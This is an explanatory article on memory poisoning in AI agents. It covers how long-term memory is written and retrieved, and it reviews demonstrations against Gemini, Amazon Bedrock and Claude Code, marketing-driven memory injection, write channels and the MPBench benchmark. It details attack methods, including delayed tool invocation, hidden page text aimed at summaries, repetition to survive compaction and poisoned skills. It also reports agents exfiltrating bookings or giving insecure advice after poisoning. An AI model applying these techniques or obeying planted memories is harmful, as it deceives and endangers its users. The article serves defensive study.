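# Memory poisoning in AI agents: checking what is written to long-term memory and isolating tenants in vector stores

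## How AI agents store and retrieve memories

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as email, files or payments. Many agents save some of the text from a user's session in a database or a folder of files and can read it again in later sessions. This saved text is the agent's long-term memory. A user therefore does not have to repeat that she is vegetarian, or which bank account a supplier uses. The ordinary process of saving and retrieving text also creates two security problems. Text from outsiders, in a web page or an email, can be saved to memory and influence the agent's actions weeks later, which researchers call memory poisoning. And when several customers share one database, one customer's saved text can appear in another's session.

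### Why a model needs stored memory

A language model works from its parameters, which a conversation doesn't change, and the text in front of it. The maximum length of that text is called the context window and is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The model loses access to any text that no longer fits in the window, and to the whole conversation once the session ends. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy, asks about dinner on a later day, and gets a suggestion of chicken.

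Larger context windows are only a partial solution. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's flagship model for long and complex tasks, accepts a million tokens at $8 per million, according to The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*. When 200,000 tokens was a common size, Chhikara and colleagues argued that larger windows delay the problem without solving it. Months of conversation will overflow any window, and a remark about diet may be buried in hours of talk about programming.

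Fetching a few notes is also far cheaper than sending everything to the model. Filling Fable's context window costs 8 dollars per call, before discounts for repeated text, and an agent can make many calls in one task. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), the company's software needs under 7,000 tokens per query on benchmarks where sending the full history takes 25,000 or more. At Fable's price, that is about 6 cents per query instead of 20.

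Agents store selected text outside the model and retrieve the small part relevant to the current request. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this token-level memory, meaning separate units that a person can read and edit. The paper distinguishes it from memory inside a model's parameters or hidden states, and describes token-level memory as the most common form.

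### One entry, from conversation to prompt

For example, a bookkeeping agent might serve two firms, Alder and Birch, and keep both firms' notes in one database. During a long chat about invoices, someone at Alder tells the agent that the supplier Norwell has an account ending in 2290. Weeks later, a colleague at Alder asks which account to pay Norwell into. The earlier chat is no longer in the agent's context window.

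An agent's memory of a conversation depends first on what is extracted from it. In the version of Mem0 that Chhikara and colleagues tested, a language model reads the newest pair of messages, along with the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation, and writes the facts worth keeping as short statements. For example, it extracts "Norwell's account ends 2290" from a chat about invoices. Each stored statement is called an entry.

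The 2025 version then had the model compare each new fact with the ten most similar stored entries and choose whether to add it, merge it into an old entry, delete an old entry that it contradicted, or do nothing. Mem0 dropped that step in April 2026 because overwriting sometimes destroyed details that mattered later. The current version only adds facts. If Norwell changes banks, the new number goes into the store beside the old one, and Mem0 relies on the search to rank the current number first, which is difficult. On BEAM, a benchmark that tests memory over histories of one million and ten million tokens, the new version scored 64.1 overall at the smaller size but 35.7 at resolving contradictions, its lowest score in any category at that size. Mem0 also now stores facts stated by the agent with the same weight as facts from the user.

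Next, an embedding model turns the entry into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Developers train these models so that texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together when read as coordinates. The memory service Zep uses 1,024 numbers for the name of a single person or thing, as Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) report in *Zep*. In an example simplified to two numbers, suppose "Norwell's account ends 2290" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and another of Alder's entries, "the office closes on Fridays", has (0, 1).

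The system saves each text and its embedding in a vector store, a database that finds the entries whose embeddings are closest to that of a query. It can also store metadata, such as the entry's date, source or owner. In the example, the owner label is an ordinary database field and does not affect the embedding.

When the colleague asks about Norwell, the question goes through the same embedding model and comes out as (0.8, 0.6). The system now needs a measure of closeness, and the usual choice is cosine similarity, which Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, write for a query *q* and an entry *e* as

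$$s(q,e)=\frac{q\cdot e}{|q|\,|e|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their directions count. The result is the cosine of the angle between them. It reaches 1 when they point the same way and falls to 0 when they stand at right angles. All three vectors in the example have length 1, so the bottom drops out:

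- "Norwell's account ends 2290": 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- "the office closes on Fridays": 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60

In angles, the first entry lies about 16 degrees from the question and the second about 53.

A top-k search ranks the entries by score and returns the best *k*. With *k* = 1, Alder's colleague gets the account entry. With *k* = 2, the search also returns the office hours, which don't help, because it returns two entries whether or not both are relevant. Xu and colleagues mostly set *k* to 10. Some systems set a minimum score, and Mem0 by default drops results that score under 0.1, though its score also reflects shared keywords and names.

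Finally, the system pastes the text of the retrieved entries into the prompt, next to the question, and the model answers that the account ends in 2290. The prompt includes little of the entry's history. The template that Rasmussen and colleagues print for Zep lists facts with the dates between which each one held, and people and things with a summary of each. It labels all of this as relevant context and has no field for who supplied a fact.

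### A store, a write function and a retrieval function

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes agent memory as three parts, (*S*, *W*, *R*). *S* is the store that persists between sessions. *W* is the write function, which uses the agent's current context to produce an update to *S*. *R* is the retrieval function, which takes a query and returns a subset of the entries in *S*. In the example, extraction and embedding belong to *W*, and the similarity search is *R*.

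The input to *W* is the whole context, which includes what the user typed and every email, document and tool result that the agent has read during the session. An agent may write to memory because the context contains a request to do so, because the model selects something as worth keeping, or during compaction, when the agent replaces a long history with a shorter summary.

In *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, every agent retrieves memories, does the task, and then writes new memories. A new entry can therefore first influence the agent in the next session, in a fresh context window that no longer contains the text the entry came from. Some products let agents write to memory before a session ends. For example, Letta, a platform for agents with memory, gives them tools to edit their notes during a conversation.

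Agent memory shares most of its machinery with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks things up in a body of documents before it answers, often with the same vector stores and similarity search. Hu and colleagues write that the two have traditionally differed in where the text comes from. A RAG collection is largely static and maintained by somebody else, whereas an agent's memory keeps growing out of the agent's own activity. They acknowledge that newer systems make this distinction less clear. In the terms above, classical RAG has an *S* and an *R*, but no *W* fed by the agent's work.

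### Kinds of memory, and kinds of memory system

Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into three kinds by content. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as Norwell's account number. Experience memory records what the agent did and how it turned out, for example that a bank rejected a transfer without an invoice number and accepted it once the agent added one. Procedural memory holds reusable instructions, such as the steps of a month-end payment run, which the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up. They rate procedural memory as a more serious target for an attacker than factual memory because a procedure directly governs what the agent does, while a fact only informs its reasoning.

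The terms for types of agent memory are not settled. Hu and colleagues also include factual and experiential memory, but their third category is working memory, the material in use during a single task. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) borrows the categories of working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory from psychology, and notes that most agents blend at least two of them.

Systems also store memories in different forms, and four designs recur in the security research. The table lists the settings Yang and colleagues used to test them.

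| System | What it stores | What one retrieval returns |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Short facts extracted from conversation | Up to 20 facts |
| A-MEM | Notes with tags and links to related notes | 5 notes, counting linked neighbours |
| Graphiti | Source texts, entities, and facts that connect entities | 10 facts |
| Letta | A core that is always in view, the conversation history, an archive | The core, plus up to 5 results each from history and archive |

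The Norwell entry followed the design of Mem0, which stores each fact as an independent statement. A-MEM keeps more in each note, which contains the original text, a timestamp, and keywords, tags and a description written by a language model. The embedding covers the original text and the model's additions. When a new note arrives, the system finds its nearest neighbours, and a model decides which of them to link to it. The model may also rewrite the descriptions and tags of those older notes based on the new one, so a single write can alter entries already in the store.

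Graphiti, the open-source engine behind Zep, builds a graph of facts. Each fact consists of two entities and the relation between them, such as "Kendra loves Adidas shoes", an example from Zep's *Context Graph overview*. Every fact has dates and a link to its source text, which Zep calls an episode. When a new fact contradicts an old one, Graphiti keeps the old fact but marks it as no longer valid. Its search combines cosine similarity, keyword matching and following connections in the graph, so it can return an entry because of what it is connected to, even if the entry's wording poorly matches the question.

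Letta's *Agent memory & architecture* describes an earlier design with tiers like a computer's, a small fast memory and a large slow one. Core blocks about the user and the agent's role stay in the context window permanently, while older messages and archived facts stay outside until the agent searches for them. According to Letta's *MemFS*, all its agents now keep their memory as text files under version control, with no vector index unless the developer installs one. Files at the top level go into the agent's system prompt, its standing instructions, on every turn, so they reach the model without a search.

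### Tenants and prompt injection

Alder and Birch are tenants of the bookkeeping agent. A tenant is a customer, team or user whose data must be kept separate from that of others on the same system. Software usually tracks tenants through metadata. In Mem0, for example, a developer attaches a user's identifier to each entry and filters by that identifier when searching. Zep creates a graph for each user and offers separate graphs for knowledge that no single user owns. Ownership is recorded by a label or by the choice of graph, and someone has to write the code that enforces it.

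Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. It works because, as Dash and colleagues point out, the model receives everything in the context window as one sequence of tokens, with no structural distinction between instructions and data. The outsider doesn't need access to the agent and can simply leave text where the agent will read it. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address, presented as the user's own preference, which causes an agent that follows the instruction to leak an invoice. Retrieved memories are added to the same sequence of tokens, so text from the memory store can influence the model just as text from an email can.

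### What the similarity score leaves out

Cosine similarity measures how close an entry is in meaning to the question, not whether the entry is true, who wrote it or who owns it. The 0.96 for Alder's account entry came from two numbers for the question and two for the entry, and all four depended only on wording. If Norwell's account really ended in other digits, the entry would still have the same text, and therefore the same embedding and score. The score would also be the same if the sentence had come from a stranger's email, or if the entry belonged to Birch. Dash and colleagues observe that agents retrieve entries without verifying their origin. Recording the origin solves only part of the problem. Zep links every fact to its source, but its paper cautions that such a link does not guarantee that the source or the fact is correct.

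## What memory poisoning is, and what it is not

Suppose a stranger emails Alder in Norwell's name and gives a new account number, ending in 7714. The bookkeeping agent reads the email while sorting the inbox and saves the number. Three weeks later, someone at Alder asks the agent to pay Norwell. The similarity search returns the stranger's number, and the agent sends the money there.

Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store an entry that serves an attacker when the agent uses it later. The attacker can be anyone who arranges the write without the informed agreement of the user or the operator, such as a thief or a marketing department.

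### Three conditions

The attack on Alder worked because three things happened in order:

1. A hostile entry entered the agent's long-term memory.
2. In a later session, the system retrieved that entry and put it in front of the model.
3. The entry changed what the agent did, in the way the attacker intended.

An attack can fail at any of these points. If Alder never pays Norwell again, the false number stays in the store but has no effect. If the agent retrieves both numbers and asks which one is right, the attack has met the second condition but not the third.

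Some definitions require only the first condition. Microsoft (2026) defines memory poisoning as an outsider injecting unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory, whether or not the assistant ever acts on them. This suits a security team, which wants to delete the entry before anyone uses it. But a count of poisoned memories under this definition can include attacks that did not succeed. *Hidden in Memory*, which studies "sleeper memory poisoning", evaluates the full sequence because a fabricated memory can go unused at first and then resurface in several later conversations.

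Each condition has a rate. The write rate is how often the agent stores the hostile entry, the retrieval rate is how often the system retrieves an entry once it is in the store, and the use rate is how often a retrieved entry changes behaviour. Their product is the end-to-end rate:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{written})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{written})\times P(\text{used}\mid\text{written and retrieved})$$

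The vertical bar means "given". If the stranger emails 100 firms like Alder, perhaps 40 agents save the number, 20 of those retrieve it when a payment comes up, and 10 of those pay. The three rates are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and their product is 0.1.

Multiplying a write rate from one experiment by a retrieval rate from another can give a result that is too high or too low, because the conditions after the bars may differ. A researcher who types hostile entries straight into a store measures how often the system retrieves the attacker's own wording. When an entry arrives through an agent, the extracting model chooses the wording, which may match later questions better or worse.

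The formula covers one later session, but a stored entry usually gets more than one chance. Write *w*, *r* and *u* for the three rates. If the later sessions were independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in *n* of them would be

$$w\,\bigl(1-(1-ru)^n\bigr)$$

With the numbers above, ten sessions raise the attacker's chance from 10% to about 38%. The true figure would be lower because real sessions aren't independent, and an agent that rejects the number once will probably reject it again. No number of sessions can raise the chance above *w*, which is 40% here. Halving the write rate halves that limit, while halving the use rate doesn't change it and may only delay a patient attacker.

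### Related attacks and ordinary mistakes

Several other failures could send Alder's money to the wrong place. They differ in where the fault is and how to remove it.

| Failure | What happens at Alder | What removes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | The agent saves a false number from an email and pays that account weeks later | Deleting the entry and anything derived from it |
| Single-session prompt injection | Instructions in an email make the agent send a payment at once | Ending the session, though the money has gone |
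| Contamination of the current context | A false number stays in the conversation and misleads later answers there | Starting a new conversation |
| Poisoned document collection | Someone slips a false supplier list into the files that the agent searches | Removing the document |
| Backdoor in the model | Training has made the model favour a certain account when a trigger phrase appears | Retraining or replacing the model |
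| Honest memory error | The agent garbles a digit when it saves the true number | Correcting the entry |

Prompt injection is the attack most similar to memory poisoning. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT services firm Conscia, is quoted in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) as saying that the effect of a prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, whereas an attacker may plant a false memory once and the assistant may act on it weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in. The two attacks often occur together, because an injected instruction can make the agent save the false memory. But memory poisoning doesn't require an injected instruction. The stranger's email to Alder could simply contain a false statement that the agent considers worth keeping.

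A contaminated conversation lies in between. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists two variants. In "Memory", the attacker gets the model to add instructions or preferences to its memory. In "Thread", the attacker relies on the model rereading earlier messages in the same conversation. Nassi, Cohen and Yair make a similar split in their study of Google's Gemini assistant and describe one as a route to the other. An injection first contaminates the current context, which then leads to a permanent change in what Gemini has saved.

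OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, uses a wider category. The sixth item in its December 2025 Top 10 for Agentic Applications is ASI06, "Memory & Context Poisoning" (OWASP, 2025). Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, describes it in the slides *Agentic Security* as adversaries who "poison RAG stores, memory, or context windows" to plant false beliefs, skew the agent's reasoning or set off "hidden or risky behaviors across sessions or agents". ASI06 therefore includes poisoned document collections and contaminated conversations as well as poisoned long-term memory.

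That breadth suits a checklist, because a developer has to protect all three. It is less helpful for measurement, because the three rates don't apply to all of them in the same way. A contaminated conversation can affect the agent without being retrieved from a store, and a document collection can be contaminated without the agent writing anything.

Poisoned training data is a separate problem, which OWASP puts in a different list under "Data and Model Poisoning". *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) reports that fewer than 300 poisoned files are enough to mislead a language model. Such files alter the model's parameters, so they can affect everyone who uses the model, and users can't find the problem by reading saved memories. A poisoned memory entry is text that a person can read and delete. However, Sotiropoulos notes that developers are moving from further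 training to memory to adapt agents, which moves some of the risks of training from controlled pipelines into running products.

Accidental errors are the hardest to tell apart from poisoning by their effects. An agent can garble an account number without an attacker, and Alder still loses track of the payment. The practical difference is that accidental errors can fall anywhere, often on details nobody will need, while an attacker chooses the one detail they can profit from.

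### Three demonstrations on commercial products

Security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in February 2025 that an uploaded document could change the memories Gemini stored about a user. In September 2024, he had made ChatGPT store a memory that its user was 102 years old, and Techzine reports that Google and other developers then restricted changes to long-term memory. Gemini generally would not call its memory tool while processing untrusted text.

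In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger describes a way around that restriction. The user uploads a document and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini include in the summary a request to save certain facts if the user gives a common short reply such as "yes". The summary ends with a friendly question that invites such a reply. When the user answers, Gemini saves the facts as though the user had asked it to. In the demonstration, Gemini again saved the age of 102, along with a belief that the earth is flat, and Rehberger confirmed the result by asking Gemini for the age.

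Rehberger reported the problem to Google in December 2024. Google rated it low in likelihood and impact, and its product team left open whether to fix it. Rehberger acknowledged that the attack needs some social engineering and that Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory, but argued that the effect on an individual user could still be significant. He recommended that Gemini ask for confirmation before it saves anything.

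*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) uses this example for ASI06. Sotiropoulos's slides describe Gemini following attacker-influenced behaviour weeks later, but Rehberger's post shows only that Gemini saved and recalled false personal facts, with no harmful action.

A later demonstration did end in one. In October 2025, Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* described an attack on a travel assistant that its researchers had built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, Amazon's cloud service for building agents. The assistant could book and cancel trips and read websites. At the end of each session, a model summarised the conversation, and Bedrock added the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

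The attacker controlled only a web page, which looked like a guide to national parks but had hidden instructions below the visible text. The attacker persuaded a user to give the assistant the link. The assistant's reply looked normal because the instructions targeted the model call that writes the summary, not the live conversation. The summary recorded the user's goals correctly but also included the attacker's instructions under an invented topic. When the user came back several days later to book a flight, the assistant booked it and, without any visible sign, sent the booking details to the attacker's server through its web-reading tool.

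The researchers call this a proof of concept and say it isn't a vulnerability in Bedrock. They used Amazon's default prompts but left its Guardrails filter off. Amazon replied that customers can easily reduce the risk by turning on its existing protections, particularly the Guardrails policy against prompt attacks. The experiment therefore shows what can happen to a minimally protected agent, but not how often the same page would get past the filter. The researchers had also given each user a separate memory, which limited the damage to one person.

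In the third case, a script wrote to the agent's memory directly, without the model choosing to save anything. Researchers at the networking company Cisco attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which keeps notes in memory files on the user's computer. They used a software repository containing a malicious package. The user asked Claude Code to set up the repository, the agent offered to install the packages it needed, and the user approved. Packages of this type can run a script during installation, and this script overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. It also changed Claude Code's global settings so that attacker-controlled text was added to every prompt, and made the memory feature turn back on if the user had turned it off.

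Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into its system prompt, so the poisoned notes reached the model with high authority. When the researchers asked where to store a secret key for an outside service, the agent recommended putting it directly in a source file the whole team would share and gave no security warning. Idan Habler, one of the researchers, said in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that a single poisoned memory could spread across sessions, users and subagents.

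Anthropic changed Claude Code in version 2.1.50 so that user memories no longer go into the system prompt. Anthropic also said that it fully trusts the machine's user and any script running as that user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. Habler's team named the attack MemoryTrap. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* calls Anthropic's change the right fix for the path the team found, but argues that other tools may trust their own saved files just as readily.

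Anthropic has a point about the entry route. An attacker who can run a script on a programmer's computer can steal the keys directly and has little need to plant bad advice about where to store them. But the case exposes a limit of write-time validation, which checks information after the agent decides to remember it and before it is stored. The script wrote directly to the files, so a check built into the agent's write function would not have run.

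The Bedrock and Claude Code attacks also had no real retrieval step to overcome, because both products loaded saved text automatically. The retrieval rate was therefore at or close to 1, and the attacker only had to get the text written to memory and then used. The three demonstrations show that each attack can work, but none measured a rate. Later sections on the routes into memory and the effects of stored entries cover controlled experiments on how often attacks work.

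### Memory poisoning as marketing

Microsoft found a version of the technique on ordinary commercial websites. Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, designed to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. Microsoft published the results in February 2026 and named the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

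The poisoning usually came through a "Summarize with AI" button. Most major assistants accept links that contain a prompt. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and then remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts included passages of advertising copy for the assistant to save. Several of the prompts came from health and finance sites, and one came from a security vendor. Website owners can add these buttons with free software, which its makers advertise as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

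Microsoft illustrates the later effect with hypothetical examples. One shows a fictional website listed as a trusted source in an assistant's saved memories. In another, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider because of a button clicked weeks earlier. Microsoft also warns that many of these sites carry comments and forums, so an assistant that treats a site as trusted may do the same with what strangers post there.

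Microsoft says that its Copilot assistant filters known injection patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users see and delete what it has saved. In several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Results varied between assistants and changed over time, and Microsoft does not say how many of the 50 prompts produced a stored entry.

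### Hard cases

A true statement can be memory poisoning, because the three conditions do not require the entry to be false. Every feature listed in the advertising copy may exist. The entry is still poisoning if it got into memory through a concealed request and the assistant later favours the product because of it, which is what the company wanted and the user never agreed to.

Memory poisoning is harder to define when nobody conceals anything. A user might ask an agent to compare sales software, and the agent might read a vendor's public page and save the main features for later. The vendor hoped to be noticed, but most people would call the page advertising and the agent's work research. Yet the saved sentence could match a planted one word for word. The difference is in how the sentence got into memory, which you can't tell from the text.

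A stale fact, by contrast, does harm without an attacker. If Norwell changes banks and the agent keeps paying the account ending in 2290, that is an ordinary memory error, because the entry was true when Alder supplied it and nobody gained from its being stored. It would become poisoning if someone who controlled the old account sent Alder a genuine but outdated invoice so that the agent would save that number again, even though the memory store could be identical in both cases.

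The "remember this source" link is the most contested case, because the user did click. The request arrives in the user's own message, so to the assistant it looks like a direct write, one the user explicitly asked for. Microsoft counts it as poisoning, and that seems right when the button promises only a summary and the user never notices the second request. If the user reads the whole prompt and sends it anyway, the entry is a preference, perhaps an unwise one. Anthropic's position on MemoryTrap points to the opposite conclusion, since it treats whatever runs under the user's account as the user's own doing. That rule gives software a clear boundary to enforce, but it doesn't distinguish a deceived user from a willing one. How much authority such an entry should carry depends on its provenance, the record of where it came from.

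### How widely attackers use it

Microsoft concluded from the number and variety of its examples that the technique is already widespread. Nine months later, in November 2026, Kasabji told O'Flaherty that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely and that the demonstrations had come mainly from researchers. His account is consistent with TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, which reported that August that the attack had worked on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, but that laboratory success figures might be optimistic.

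Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. Microsoft stresses that every case it found involved a real business and none involved hackers or scammers. Kasabji tracks criminals and hostile states. Both statements would be true if dozens of companies were planting flattering notes about themselves in assistants' memories while criminals kept to methods they know.

Microsoft's numbers also measure attempts. A link in an email shows that a company wanted to write to someone's memory. It doesn't show that the recipient clicked, that the assistant saved the entry, or that a recommendation changed weeks later, so the evidence doesn't establish even the first of the three conditions. Finding thirty-one companies in two months of traffic shows that the practice is real, but not that it is "widespread" in the sense of affecting many users.

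The absence of known criminal cases is also weak evidence. The harm appears long after the entry is written, in a session where the attacker does nothing, and a victim who pays the wrong account may blame a clerical mistake. Investigators would have to search the agent's memory and trace an entry to its source, which is difficult in many systems. Companies have tried memory poisoning for promotion, and researchers have shown that it can steal data, but none of these four public cases shows a criminal using it to harm a real victim.

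## How hostile content gets written into memory

An outsider who emails Alder can get content into the bookkeeping agent's memory only if the agent writes it there. Dash and colleagues describe four routes, which they call write channels, and define each by what triggers the write and what determines the stored text. One channel produces direct writes, which follow an explicit request to remember something. The other three produce inferred writes, in which the model selects what to keep.

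The attacker in their analysis is fairly weak and can't read the memory, change the system prompt, pose as the user or see the model's reasoning. The attacker knows only what is in the agent's public documentation.

### Explicit instructions

The simplest trigger for a memory write is a request to remember something. If Alder's bookkeeper types "remember that Norwell invoices on the first of the month", the agent stores that sentence more or less unchanged, without evaluating it, so whoever writes the request also decides what is stored.

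A request to save something to memory can work even when it arrives in an email, because the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. The same weakness underlies prompt injection in general. Attackers use the same language as users, including verbs like "save", the phrase "from now on", and statements about what the user prefers.

Attackers can also delay the write with a command that takes effect only when the user gives an expected reply, such as "yes". Rehberger attacked Gemini this way.

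An agent can also ignore a hostile instruction and still store it in memory. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues added one hostile instruction to a tool result and ran the agent on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Depending on the memory system, the agent carried out the instruction during that session in 21% to 25% of runs, and the instruction or part of its meaning was in memory afterwards in 61% to 99% of runs. Some of the difference may come from tasks that gave the agent no opportunity to carry out the instruction. But these memory systems process the record of the whole session, including tool results, so they can store an instruction that the agent didn't follow.

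### Standing policies in the system prompt

Many agents have a general instruction in their system prompt to save useful information. Anything the agent reads can then trigger a write, and the model decides what counts as useful and how to word the entry.

HERMES, an open-source agent from Nous Research, saves preferences, facts about its environment, corrections, project conventions and completed work without waiting for a request, according to the company's *Persistent Memory*. A background review after a turn can add more. Users can require approval for every write, but by default the agent writes without it.

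Such policies are easy to exploit because they are vague. Words like "important" and "relevant" describe what a text is about, so a stranger can meet the criteria by writing about an important subject. A bookkeeping agent should keep new bank details for a regular supplier, so the email about account 7714 fits the policy better than most of Alder's legitimate mail does.

*Hidden in Memory* compares the system prompts it used for Claude and GPT models. The Claude prompt includes an explicit warning about malicious memories, while the GPT prompt includes an instruction to avoid storing trivial or sensitive data but no warning about attackers.

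Lost attribution makes vague policies worse. When a user's messages, emails and tool results share one context, the model can't reliably identify where each piece of text came from, and the memory entry it writes may not mention a source.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models write memories that imply more authority than their source had, for example by recording a third party's report about where the user lived as a plain fact about the user. The study used 350 pairs of conversation histories, with both histories in a pair built around the same claim. In one, the user stated the claim, and in the other, it came from a source such as an outside report, a tool result or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopted it. Seven models wrote memories from these histories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from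 real systems such as Mem0, Graphiti and Letta.

This happened in 48 of the 49 combinations, and in 17.8% of cases on average. Model averages ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The 17.8% figure makes the models look better at keeping source information than they were, because in 74% of cases they didn't store the claim at all. About two thirds of the claims they did store lost the source information that mattered. GPT-5.5 did well largely because it stored only 11.2% of these claims, and the one combination with no failures stored none.

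When the researchers required models to keep the claim but said nothing about sources, the claim's authority was inflated in 55.8% of cases. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement cut that to 9.9%, which still leaves an attacker about one chance in ten.

### Compaction

The software triggers compaction, usually when the context window is nearly full or a session ends. The summary's content depends on the compaction prompt and on what the model selects as important from the history. Some summaries only help an agent continue its current task and disappear with the session, while others become long-term memory, as with the Bedrock travel assistant. According to the *Memory overview* for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, the software also runs a silent turn before compaction that reminds the agent to save important context to a memory file.

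Summarization prompts often don't tell the model to filter content by source. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces one such prompt from the command-line version of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The summary should include progress and decisions, important context, constraints or user preferences, remaining steps and critical data, but not who supplied any of them. A "user preference" that a stranger wrote into a document therefore fits the prompt as well as a real one.

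Repetition makes a hostile claim more likely to survive summarisation. An attacker can state the claim several times across a document, in the same words or in paraphrase, and the summarising model tends to treat the repetition as a sign of importance. The attacker also has some control over when compaction happens, because a long document can use up enough of the context window to trigger it while the hostile passage is still in the context.

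Summaries can acquire false permissions even without an attacker. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested small open-weight models on office and programming tasks with a fixed record of what the agent was allowed to do, and compared their summaries with that record. On new task instances, two models invented a restriction in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries and a permission in 0.1% and 1.3%. These are probably underestimates, because the AI models that confirmed the errors were given only summaries that a rule-based program had flagged.

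The origins of the false permissions are more worrying than their number. Of the 42 that Chu traced in the main test tasks, 18 followed an approval that somebody had withdrawn. In 21 others, a person with no power to approve anything had made a remark, such as that small scheduling changes don't need sign-off, and the models turned it into a permission. An attacker could try for the same result by leaving a casual remark in a shared document, without addressing the agent.

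More capable models seem to catch crude injections. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that leading models marked injected instructions in their summaries but rarely marked injected data. They also found that Claude Code and Codex put the summary back into the conversation as a user message.

### Turning a finished task into a skill

Some agents save instructions for their own later use, depending on how a task went. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, HERMES saves a skill when it has worked out a multi-step procedure worth repeating, found a way past errors, or been corrected by the user. The agent decides which steps to include.

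Suppose a file tells Alder's agent to download the current supplier list from a certain website before the month-end payments. The agent does so, the payments go through, and it saves the procedure, so the download becomes part of Alder's payment routine. The record of a successful run doesn't distinguish steps the agent needed from steps an outsider added.

The recommended format for skills makes it harder to trace where their instructions came from. Nous Research wants skills to contain general rules and to leave out dates, quoted chat and the incident behind each rule. This is sensible for a manual, but it removes the details that would have shown Alder where the download step came from.

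Dash and colleagues argue that skills can reinforce their own errors. Each run that ends without an error counts as evidence that the procedure works, and later revisions build on it. Other steps may come to depend on the supplier list, so removing the download would break the routine. This account is plausible, but their experiment checked a stored skill in only one follow-up session, so it didn't test whether the hostile step becomes more entrenched over many rounds.

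Three other studies suggest that attackers could practically plant behaviour in an agent's skills. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker contributes some of the task records from which a system learns its skills. The system adopts a behaviour only if it looks useful, recurrent and general. With attacker support at 10%, six models wrote the planted behaviour, a harmless marker, into a skill in 546 of 600 trials (91%).

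*SkillPoison* (2026) explains that the best steps for an attacker to plant are ones that work, because the system has no basis for learning an action that makes the task fail. A step that is valid in one setting can build a record of success there, and the system may then apply it where it does damage. *SkillJack* (2026) reports that in two independently built systems, extraction can make hostile material look clean because the compression removes suspicious wording and keeps the action.

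### Strong and weak signals

Attacks also differ in how easy they are to detect from the text alone. Suppose a stationery shop wants Alder's agent to favour it. Its email could have a footer asking AI assistants to remember that Alder prefers this shop. This is a strong-signal attack, because the footer contains a recognisable command that a program could search for. The email could instead mention that Alder usually buys its stationery there. This is a weak-signal attack, because the sentence contains no command and an honest sender could write the same words.

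The distinction is about how visible an attack is, not how much harm it can do, and it is somewhat rough. Dash and colleagues class repetition before compaction as a strong signal, but their instructions for generating test cases include versions that blend the claim into each section's ordinary prose. A reader or a filter might well miss those.

### The MPBench experiment

To compare the channels, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases in six attack classes. Five classes have 600 cases each. The sixth has 240 cases, which test whether an attacker can plant a step in a skill. These were run only on HERMES, because OpenClaw had no equivalent channel. The tasks cover seven areas of work, including email, calendars, web browsing and running code. Each case follows a template, with the variable parts written by the language model Llama 3.1 70B.

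Each case has a user's request, outside material containing the hostile text, the instruction the attacker wants stored, and a follow-up question. The agent first carries out the request. A separate judging model then checks the memory store for an entry that encodes the attacker's instruction, in any wording. In a new session, the agent receives the follow-up question, and the judging model checks whether the response reflects the stored instruction. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with their default prompts and memory settings.

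The table gives the write rate, the later effect (the share of stored entries that changed the agent's response in the follow-up session), and the end-to-end rate, which is the product of the two. The later effect combines the retrieval and use rates, which MPBench didn't measure separately.

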